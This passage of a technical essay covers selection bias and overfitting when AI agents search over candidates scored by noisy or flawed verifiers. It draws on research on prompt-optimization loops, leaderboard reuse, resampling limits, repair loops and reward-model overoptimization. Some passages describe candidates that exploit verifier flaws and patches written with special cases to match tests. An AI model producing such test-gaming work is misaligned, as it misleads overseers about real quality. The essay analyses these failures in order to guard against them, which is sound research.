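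This correction works only if the prior is about right. Suppose the 16 prompts are equally accurate, but the agent assumes that their true accuracies vary by 4.6 points. It will remove only half of the 8-point excess and expect the winner to be right 74% of the time. If it gets the spread right but puts the mean at 60% instead of 70%, its estimates will be 5 points too low. A normal prior also implies that exceptional candidates are very rare, so if they are more common than that, the correction will shrink their scores too much.

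*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends Smith and Winkler's method, and its readers asked where the prior should come from. An agent can take it from past searches on similar tasks, or estimate it from the current scores by subtracting the noise variance from their total variance. The second approach is imprecise with only sixteen scores. If the prompts were identical, the standard deviation of their scores would fall between about 3.0 and 6.2 points in 95% of searches, so an agent could easily mistake noise for real differences.

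### Reusing the same items round after round

In these examples, the agent wrote all its candidates before it saw any scores. In an adaptive search, it uses earlier scores to write new candidates, and it often tests them all on the same selection set. The error can then grow much faster with the number of candidates than it would if the agent had written them all in advance.

For example, suppose a selection set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an agent knows none of the answers. It submits 100 lists of random guesses and learns each list's score. The best list will score about 54%. But the agent can flip every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote of the 100 lists on each question. The resulting list scores about 60% on the selection set, although it would score only about 50% on new questions. Each score provides a little information about the answers, and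 the vote combines it. An agent that keeps every small edit that raises its score accumulates gains due to chance in a similar way.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that how much selection can distort the best score depends on how much the agent learns about the items during the search. There are at most 2ᵏ possible sets of k yes-or-no answers, so an agent that receives k answers can arrive at no more than 2ᵏ different candidates, and a standard bound for that many fixed candidates applies. With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the score of one fixed candidate is within 4.3 points of its true quality. The margin is 6.3 points after six yes-or-no answers and 9.4 after twenty. The error message from a failed test usually contains far more information than a single yes or no.

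Dwork and colleagues' *Thresholdout* algorithm limits what the agent learns. It uses training items, which the agent can study freely, and a separate holdout set, which only the algorithm can see:

1. The agent submits a candidate, and the algorithm scores it on both sets.
2. The algorithm compares the difference between the scores with a threshold that includes some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the training score. The agent learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
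4. If the difference is above the threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout score with random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise keeps any single holdout item from influencing the answers much. The number of candidates the algorithm can check grows exponentially with n, the number of holdout items, as long as the number that overfit grows no faster than n². An agent whose candidates usually do as well on new items as on the training items can therefore use the holdout set for a very long time.

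Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, address a narrower problem. Companies such as Kaggle run machine-learning competitions in which participants submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, as in the voting example. But a leaderboard only has to be accurate about the best entry so far. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, uses this to reveal less:

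1. The organizer chooses a step size, such as 2 percentage points.
2. When an entry arrives, the algorithm scores it on the hidden answers.
3. If the score beats the best published score by more than the step, the algorithm rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it.
4. Otherwise it publishes the old best score again.

Suppose the step is 2 points and the best published score is 70%. An entry that scores 71% gets the answer "70%", and one that scores 74.3% gets "74%", so the participant doesn't see small lucky improvements. The published score can rise at most about 50 times, however many entries the participant submits. A short record of when it rose and by how much contains everything the participant has learned, so the argument about counting answers applies here too.

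With n items and k submissions, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). No method can guarantee an error below the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/2). Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a deliberate attempt to inflate scores. The ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder had only a small error. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, where participants had overfitted little, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly.

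The Ladder's guarantee requires a million items for an error of one percentage point, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), although the Ladder may do better in practice than this worst-case bound suggests. A participant can also get around the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission. An operator who ran many copies of an agent and pooled their scores would weaken the protection in the same way. Both algorithms depend on someone keeping the items out of the agent's reach.

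### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effects of selection and reuse in a common kind of agent loop. A language model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions of the instruction. It tests them on a selection set of n items and adopts the best version if it scores higher than the current one, a rule called *greedy acceptance*. The loop then repeats with the same items.

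In their model of one round, the measured gain of a new version is its true gain plus two errors. One error is common to all four versions because the agent compares them with the same current instruction. The other is specific to each version and has standard deviation e. If true gains have standard deviation s and the items are fresh, the measured gain of the best version exceeds its true gain by

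(1 − h) × κ × √(s² + e²)

on average. Here h is s²/(s² + e²), as before, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are versions, which is 1.03 for four. The common error doesn't appear in the formula because it averages zero on fresh items.

Suppose true gains vary by 7 points and e is 6 points with 16 items. The expected excess is then 4 points. With 256 items, e falls to 1.5 points and the expected excess falls to 0.3.

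The excess is larger among the versions the agent adopts, because it rejects those that score low by chance. Suppose a version is truly worse than the current instruction by e. Its score is unbiased, but if the agent adopts it only after measuring a gain, the measured gain exceeds the true gain by about 1.53e on average.

Shrinkage also gives the best rule for a single round. If the errors are independent, the agent should adopt the top-scoring version only when its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ is the average true gain, s is the standard deviation of the true gains, and e is the standard deviation of the measurement errors. If rewrites lose 7 points on average, s is 7 and e is 6, the threshold is about 5 points.

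Rewrites usually make things worse. In some of their loops, Hu and Tang also tested every version on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later versions improved on the current one. When the loop scored versions on 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured advantage over its round's average remained on other items.

The model predicted the first round of ordinary loops well on average. The measured gains of versions adopted in that round were too high by 9.1 points with 16 items, where the model predicted 9.0, and by 3.2 points with 64 items, where it predicted 3.8. Predictions for individual settings with 16 items were off by as much as 6 points, but each setting had only four to six adoptions.

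In later rounds, luck on the same items has usually raised the current instruction's score, which makes it harder to beat. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. It may explain why later adoptions with 16 items overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 under the model for fresh items. The overstatement still accumulates from one adoption to the next.

### The pre-registered experiment

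Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and design before starting 336 further runs. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 were complete. The main runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each condition had eight runs of 20 rounds. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

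These are the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

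The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant on every task except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On that task, scores on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. The larger set led to better instructions only on TREC, and it required 16 times as many evaluations.

Hu and Tang also tested three more cautious acceptance rules. One shrinks measured gains using a prior from earlier runs. Another, *select-then-confirm*, chooses a version on half the items and adopts it only if it also wins on the other half. The third uses McNemar's test, a significance test that counts only the items on which two versions differ. With 16 items, none reliably improved whole runs. The shrinkage rule finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1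 above, and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below. McNemar's test missed 7.4 and 12.3 points of the available gain on TREC because it rarely accepted anything.

The shrinkage rule had looked better on isolated decisions with fresh items, beating greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision. Lock-in may explain the difference, since it already makes greedy acceptance more cautious when a loop reuses its items. Drawing fresh items every round did not help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. The loop adopted twice as many versions but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3, though this comparison had only three runs per condition.

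### Two prompt optimizers

The same problem appears in published tools. GEPA has a model rewrite a prompt after reviewing the prompt's failures, and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and compared the validation scores with accuracy on the 600 held-out items.

With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, GEPA's validation score rose by 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77 the score rose by 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K it rose by 6.2 points, although the prompt had become 0.9 points worse. With 256 items, measured and real gains differed by at most 3 points. When GEPA started from a prompt it had already optimized, the validation score on 16 items rose by another 25 points on both TREC and Banking77,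 but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

A larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but did not lead to better prompts. At the same budget, a 16-item set allowed about ten times as many rewrites, which seems to have made up for the poorer selection. MIPROv2 chose from largely the same instructions with either set, and the larger one raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points. On Banking77 with 16 items, MIPROv2 returned prompts that were 1.6 points worse than the original, despite a 5-point improvement in their validation scores.

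All these experiments concern written instructions for tasks with definite answers. Hu and Tang did not test coding agents, whose results can also vary between attempts at the same item.

### Checking the winner on fresh items

The simplest way to measure a search's gain is to test the original and final candidates on items the search did not use. Hu and Tang tried this on 151 runs with 16 selection items. Testing the original and final instructions on 64 fresh items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 used by the search. The gain measured on the selection set was 10.8 points too high on average, and the check removed this bias. The root-mean-square error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

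Shrinking the measured gains, which required no extra evaluations, also removed nearly all the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. The correction was too large on TREC and too small on the other tasks. Shrinkage relies on differences between versions in the same round, so it cannot detect luck that has built up in all of them.

An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average true gain in these runs, 6.2 points. The size of check an agent needs depends on how often the two candidates get different results. If they differ on a share d of items, the standard error of the measured gain on m items is about √(d/m). At d = 16%, this gives:

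| Fresh items | Standard error | Gain equal to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 256 | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 1,024 | 1.25 points | 2.5 points |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many items. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points on their tasks would take a few hundred items.

A check on fresh items becomes biased if the agent responds to a disappointing result by searching again and testing the next winner on the same items. Fresh items from the same source also can't reveal a flaw in the scoring, because a candidate that exploits the flaw will do so on those items too.

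### Reporting how well a search method works

A check on fresh items measures one candidate. Someone comparing search methods or deciding how much to spend on tuning needs to know how good the candidates from each method tend to be. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a procedure called SIREN for this purpose:

1. Finish the search and fix a shortlist of candidates.
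2. Take a pool of items that the search did not use, and split it randomly in two.
3. Score the shortlist on one half and give candidates with higher scores more weight.
4. Use those weights to average the candidates' scores on the other half.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the experiments, and average the results.

To calculate a confidence interval, SIREN randomly reweights the items many times, without rerunning the search. The calculation accounts for each item's effect on both the weights and the final scores. The guarantee holds for large item pools and a fixed shortlist, so the interval doesn't include the variation from rerunning the search.

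Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with eleven language models and two search methods. The highest score on the evaluation pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points. However, the reference was the long-run result of SIREN's own weighting rule, so part of the difference arises because the highest score measures a different quantity.

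That difference matters because the weights in these experiments were nearly equal. If two candidates score 80% and 70%, SIREN gives them weights of about 52% and 48% and reports about 75%. That is the average score of a rule that picks almost at random from the shortlist, but most agents submit the top candidate. SIREN can put more weight on the top candidate, but its guarantee requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, the intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time when the rule always picked the top candidate, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with smooth weights.

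## When further search makes the accepted result worse

An agent with an accurate verifier and unlimited time and compute has no reason to stop before it reaches a perfect score, because it can always keep its best candidate. If the verifier makes mistakes, each further attempt may find a good candidate, but it may also produce a bad one that the agent wrongly accepts, so there can be a best number of attempts even when time and compute are unlimited.

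### How much a pass is worth

Take a verifier that only passes or fails, and an agent that submits the first candidate to pass. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the verifier passes a correct candidate, and f the chance that it passes a wrong one. An attempt produces a correct pass with probability tp and a wrong pass with probability f(1 − p). The chance that a passing candidate is correct, called the *precision*, is therefore

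tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a verifier passes every correct candidate and 5% of wrong ones. If half the agent's candidates are correct, 95% of the candidates that pass are correct. If only one candidate in 100 is correct, that figure falls to 17%.

When the agent makes independent attempts at a single task, p, t and f stay the same, so a pass on the hundredth attempt is as reliable as a pass on the first. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the chance of ending with a correct answer after at most N attempts as the precision times 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the chance that an attempt passes. More attempts make a pass more likely, but the chance of ending with a correct answer can't exceed the precision. If attempts use no resources, the agent should continue until one passes, provided the precision is high enough to justify accepting a pass, and otherwise it shouldn't start.

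### Why late passes are less reliable

An agent usually faces a mix of tasks and doesn't know how hard each one is. It tends to find a passing result quickly on easy tasks, so the tasks still without one after several failures are mostly hard. On hard tasks, a larger share of passing results are wrong.

Suppose the agent succeeds on half its attempts at easy tasks and on 1% of its attempts at hard ones, and the two kinds of task are equally common. As before, every correct candidate passes the check, and so do 5% of wrong ones.

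| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are easy | Chance that a pass is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87% |
| 2 | 34% | 81% |
| 3 | 20% | 71% |
| 4 | 11% | 59% |
| 5 | 6% | 45% |
| 6 | 3% | 34% |

If accepting a wrong result does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, a passing result is worth accepting only when it is more likely right than wrong, so the agent should give up after four failures, even if a fifth attempt took no time or compute. If the harm is four times the benefit, a passing result has to be more than 80% likely to be right, and the agent should give up after two failures. If the harm is eight times the benefit, the agent shouldn't attempt these tasks at all.

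An agent that never gives up can solve more tasks than one that tries only once and still score lower, because it also submits more wrong answers. With one attempt per task, an agent gets 26% of tasks right and 4% wrong, and submits nothing for the rest. With up to four attempts, it gets 47% right and 11% wrong. If it never gives up, it gets 56% right and 44% wrong. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, the average scores per task are 0.22, 0.36 and 0.12.

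That conclusion depends on wrong answers doing damage. Under the formula λQ − cost, which treats a wrong patch like an empty one, free search should never stop, because the share of tasks solved keeps rising. Let R be the value of a correct result, D the damage from a wrong one, c the cost of an attempt and p̂ the agent's current estimate of its success rate. If t and f are the same for every task, another attempt is worth making when

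t·p̂·R − f(1 − p̂)·D > c.

For the $10 fault at $0.50 per attempt, the agent stopped after 18 failures, when its chance of success fell to 5%. If 5% of wrong patches pass and each of those does $10 of damage when submitted, the break-even chance rises to 9.5%, and the agent should stop after nine failures.

Real task sets vary this much in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark on 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer to 96% of them. Iyengar found that the actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

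### What experiments found in 2024

Repeated attempts looked like an inexpensive substitute for a better model in 2024, when *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues) measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. To turn all of that coverage into solved tasks, an agent would have to run the benchmark's own tests on every candidate.

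Without such a check, extra attempts helped much less. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues used majority voting or reward models to choose one answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model was producing correct answers that these methods failed to select.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured what happens when the verifier is a set of imperfect tests. The researchers used two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the verifier and much larger extended test suites as the oracle. For each model, they gathered at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

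One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded every number down to an integer passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the extended ones.

Programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. No amount of resampling could bring those models up to GPT-4o's accuracy.

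Stroebl and colleagues replayed the HumanEval programs in 1,000 random orders to find the best limit on the number of attempts. They scored a correct acceptance as 1, no acceptance as 0, and a wrong acceptance as a loss of between 0 and 8, with no penalty for computing. When the loss was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared.

They also built a model with easy and hard tasks like the one above. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of HumanEval tasks were easy, and the average success rate was 87% on those and 13% on the rest. A quarter of wrong programs passed the tests. At these rates, a program that passes is correct 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the agent should give up after two failures.

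The best limit on attempts varied between models. Reliability fell quickly for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, so many more attempts were worthwhile with Code Llama when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Most of the gap between weak and strong models came from problems with poor tests.

All these models are now old, and the problems are far simpler than repairing a software library, so an agent today shouldn't reuse the limit of five. It can set its own limit with the same method, by replaying past attempts, scoring them with the oracle and finding where the average value peaks.

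### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

An agent with a fixed budget can spend it on more attempts, a stronger model or more checking. Iyengar proposes a method called SPLIT for dividing the budget among these. The operator first runs sample tasks, typically with 8 to 64 attempts each, and has the oracle label the attempts. From these labels, SPLIT estimates how success rates and verifier errors vary across tasks, predicts the result of each way of dividing the budget, and picks the one with the best predicted result.

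Iyengar tested this on recorded attempts at mathematics, science and programming tasks. On unseen tasks, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight in every setting. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. "Use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on MATH because it submitted nothing when budgets were too small for even one attempt with that model.

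Stricter checking did not always help either. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that made one attempt per fault fixed 32.5% of the faults. It fixed only 25.1% when it submitted only patches that a language-model judge rated more likely right than wrong, because the judge also rejected good patches and the agent had no second attempt. The filter became worthwhile with four or more attempts.

Asking more judges helps only when their errors differ. Extra votes raise precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, if they increase the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter and increased correct ones by 7%. On MATH-500, wrong acceptances rose by 5% and correct ones by less than 3%, so precision fell. A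 third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further votes mostly repeated the same mistake.

Changing the model can change the verifier's error rate too. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of *passing* programs that were wrong. That share can fall while the first rises. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong one is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. A passing program is right 88% of the time for the weak model and 97% for the strong one, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them. An operator who switches models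 therefore has to measure the verifier's error rate again.

An agent that chooses at random among passing candidates gains nothing by searching after the first one passes. Iyengar found that when each task had its own budget, stopping there saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no change in the success rate. Using the saved budget on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a point. Iyengar's measure scores a wrong submission the same as an empty one, so a user who considers a wrong answer worse than none should give up on hard tasks sooner than SPLIT would.

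### Repairs that damage a correct candidate

Many agents revise one candidate instead of starting again. A repair can fix a wrong candidate, but it can also break a correct one that the verifier rejected by mistake.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe this with two probabilities. A repair fixes a wrong candidate with probability α and breaks a correct one with probability β. If the agent believes that its candidate is correct with probability b, one more repair changes that probability by

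(1 − b)α − bβ.

A repair raises the probability b that a candidate is correct only when b is below α/(α + β), where α is the fraction of wrong candidates that repairs fix and β is the fraction of correct ones they break. If α is 30% and β is 10%, the boundary is 75%. One repair then raises a 60% chance of being correct to 66% but lowers a 90% chance to 84%. If repairs continue indefinitely, both approach 75%.

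A better verifier doesn't move this boundary, but it helps the agent judge which side of it a candidate is on. The rule that Wu and colleagues propose, VRR-Stop, works as follows:

1. Ask the verifier about the current candidate eight times and count the votes to accept.
2. Use Bayes' rule and the verifier's estimated error rates to update b.
3. Repair the candidate if b is below the boundary, and otherwise submit it.
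4. After a repair, adjust b for the chances of fixing and breaking the candidate, then repeat, up to five repairs.

The operator estimates α and β from at most 300 labelled pairs of candidates before and after repair, and estimates the verifier's errors without labels, from patterns in the verifier's repeated votes.

Wu and colleagues also tested a more cautious rule, VRR-Guard, which keeps the original candidate unless a later one gets at least five more votes than the original, out of eight. The results are the shares of correct final answers on GSM8K. The "stress" settings use a mismatched prompt. Discrimination is how much more often the verifier accepts a correct answer than a wrong one.

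| Setting | Verifier's discrimination | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B, favourable | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen-3B, stress | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B, stress | 0.18 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, stress | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

The main reported result is that the rule gained 60.6 percentage points over making five repairs in the Qwen-3B stress setting. This gain mostly reflects the damage from repeated repair rather than the value of the rule, because the gain over making no repairs was 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. In the favourable setting, five repairs did better than either rule. The confidence boundary was 95% in that setting and 29% under stress, so no single threshold would suit both.

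The Llama result shows how VRR-Stop can fail. The verifier accepted correct and wrong answers almost equally often, so its votes provided little information for estimating its errors. VRR-Stop estimated that the verifier rejected 8% of correct answers, but it rejected 61%. VRR-Stop therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of a mistake and repaired answers that were already right. Before relying on such a rule, an operator can use labelled examples to check that the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones.

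Automatic repair can make results worse even with a good verifier. In one test, the verifier had a discrimination of 0.81, but five compulsory repairs still reduced the share of correct answers from 72.7% to 9.7%. The agent therefore needs the option to keep its candidate unchanged.

### When the highest score is a bad sign

With graded scores, a rare flaw in the verifier is enough to give a free search a best length. Suppose true quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and scores are exact with one exception. One candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw, gets a perfect score and is worthless. This is how best-of-n does:

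| Candidates drawn | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |

The best n is 31. Beyond that, the improvement among candidates that don't exploit the flaw is too small to make up for the growing chance of drawing a worthless one that does. A high score threshold for stopping causes the same problem. An agent that accepts the first candidate scoring above 0.9 gets an average true quality of 0.94, but one that waits for a score above 0.999 gets 0.50, because half the candidates it accepts exploit the flaw.

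Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed a rise and fall of this kind with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the oracle. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the oracle's judgements and used them as verifiers. They then used a verifier to choose the best of n responses and scored the winner with the oracle. As n grew, the oracle's score rose at first and later fell.

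The formula that fitted their results measures how far selection moves the output away from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-n, a standard measure of this distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gain in true reward is

d(α − βd),

where α and β now depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, which it did well.

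Because d grows very slowly with n, overshooting the peak slightly loses little of the gain. If the peak is at n = 150, the formula implies that a quarter of the gain is gone by about n = 23,000 and all of it by about 26 million. Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to get high scores, also produced a rise and fall, but with a different formula.

For true quality to fall as the search continues, high scores must become less trustworthy towards the top of the range. Ordinary measurement noise is not enough to cause this fall. If true quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, the shrinkage formula implies that a candidate with a higher score is still better on average. The winner's score overstates its quality because of the winner's curse, but a longer search doesn't make the winner worse.

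Gao and colleagues suspect that further search makes the accepted result worse when it selects responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

An ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem. In the example with the rare flaw, the verifier's root-mean-square error is only 0.03. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a lower bound on how much best-of-N can lose despite a small average error. Let ε be the root-mean-square error over the responses the language model normally gives. A response with probability 3/N contributes little to this average, so its own error can be about ε√(N/3). Yet N draws include it at least 95% of the time. In their construction, best-of-N falls short of the best policy by at least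 about 0.17ε√N, so four times as many draws double the guaranteed shortfall.

This is a worst case, and many reward models will do better. An operator can look for the peak by scoring a sample of candidates with the oracle and comparing the results at different values of n. According to Wu and colleagues, HedgeTune, a 2025 method by Khalaf and colleagues, tunes how strongly such procedures select.

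More training data for the verifier raises the peak, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain. If the reward model learned from M comparisons between pairs of responses, and rewards vary with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}).

K is the largest divergence the agent allows, and q is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, stricter selection cannot raise this limit. Even if every response were relevant, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only 37%.

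Their experiments covered that range. The oracle was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the verifiers had 0.6 to 4 billion. For each verifier, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest verifier, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

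The theory explains why gains level off, but not why they fall. It assumes a reward model that scores each response by the average true reward implied by the data. Choosing the response with the highest score then cannot reduce the true reward on average, for the same reason that correctly shrunk scores remain accurate after selection. Real reward models don't have that property, so the agent still has to guard against further search making the result worse.

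### Limiting the damage from hidden costs

When nobody knows where a verifier's flaws are, the agent can limit how strongly it selects. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizers* for this purpose. A quantilizer takes candidates from a base distribution, such as a language model's ordinary output, ranks them by score and picks at random from a top fraction. If that fraction is 10%, no candidate becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so expected harm of any kind can grow by at most a factor of ten.

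Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. Let X₁ to Xₙ be independent draws from the base distribution, and let c(X) be any hidden cost of accepting X. The cost can be unknown to the agent, but it can't be negative. Whichever draw the agent picks, its cost is one term of a sum with no negative terms, so

c(chosen candidate) ≤ c(X₁) + … + c(Xₙ).

Every draw has the same expected cost, E[c(X)]. Taking the average of both sides gives

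E[c(chosen candidate)] ≤ n × E[c(X)].

The proof holds for any scores and any way the agent uses them to choose. It also covers an agent that stops early, in which case the factor is the average number of draws instead of the maximum. The decision to draw again depends only on earlier draws, so each draw the agent makes still has expected cost E[c(X)]. If an agent makes five draws on average, selection multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most five.

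The bound can be nearly exact. In the rare-flaw example, an ordinary draw is worthless with probability 0.1%. Best-of-31 accepts a worthless candidate with probability 3.05%, and the bound is 3.1%.

When there are many draws, a quantilizer does better than taking the highest score. If the agent draws 1,000 candidates and picks at random from the top 100, the factor is 10 and the average true quality is about 0.94, compared with 0.37 for the single highest score. Best-of-10 has the same factor and averages 0.90, but it needs 990 fewer draws.

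The bound is most useful for rare and serious harms. It is little help with ordinary mistakes, because if half of all candidates are wrong, it already reaches 100% at n = 2. Applying it also requires some knowledge of the base distribution. If the oracle checks 300 candidates drawn from it and finds no harmful ones, the harmful share is below about 1% with 95% confidence, so best-of-10 could still accept a harmful candidate up to 10% of the time. The bound covers only harm from the accepted candidate, not damage a candidate does while the agent tests it.

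The proof fails for adaptive search because later candidates don't come from the base distribution. Suppose one patch in 1,000 would normally contain special cases written to match the tests. An agent's first patch fails, and the error message shows the expected output. The agent may now be very likely to write a patch with such special cases. After two attempts, the chance of having accepted a harmful patch could be close to 100%, compared with a bound of 0.2% for independent draws.

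The chosen candidate's loss is still no more than the sum of all the candidates' losses, but those losses can now be large. A similar bound would require knowing that the next candidate's expected loss stays below some small number after every possible history of scores and error messages. Establishing this takes evidence from searches in which the agent saw its scores, not just a random sample of first attempts. Hegazy and colleagues' procedure requires labelled logs of this kind.

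## Testing one claim repeatedly without inflating the error rate

An agent with only one candidate can still fool itself through optional stopping, as when an agent keeps timing a patch in batches of ten until the new version looks faster. Suppose it calculates a *p-value* after each batch and accepts the patch as soon as the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the patch has no effect.

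A threshold of 0.05 limits false positives to 5% if the agent calculates the p-value once, at a sample size it chose in advance. Further looks raise the error, and Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out how quickly in a 1969 paper. These are the figures for normally distributed measurements and equally spaced looks, as tabulated by Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*:

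| Number of looks | Chance of a p-value below 0.05 at some look |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

These percentages count errors in both directions. An agent that accepts the patch only when it seems faster, and ignores results where it seems slower, would have about half the error rate after ten looks.

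If the agent keeps looking forever, it will eventually get a false positive. Suppose it looks after 10 timings, then 1,000, then 100,000, and so on. At each new look, the older data make up only 1% of the total, so the look is almost a fresh test with its own 5% chance of error. The chance of at least one false positive grows slowly, though, because each of these tests needs 100 times as much data as the last. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) reports that in website experiments, the error is already a serious practical problem at 10,000 observations, a common sample size.

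### Wald's test

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald described a test that lets an agent check the results after every observation, provided it states two precise hypotheses in advance. Suppose the agent runs two versions of a program on the same items and counts only those where one version is right and the other is wrong. The first hypothesis is that the new version is no better, so it wins half of these disagreements on average. The second is that it wins 75% of them.

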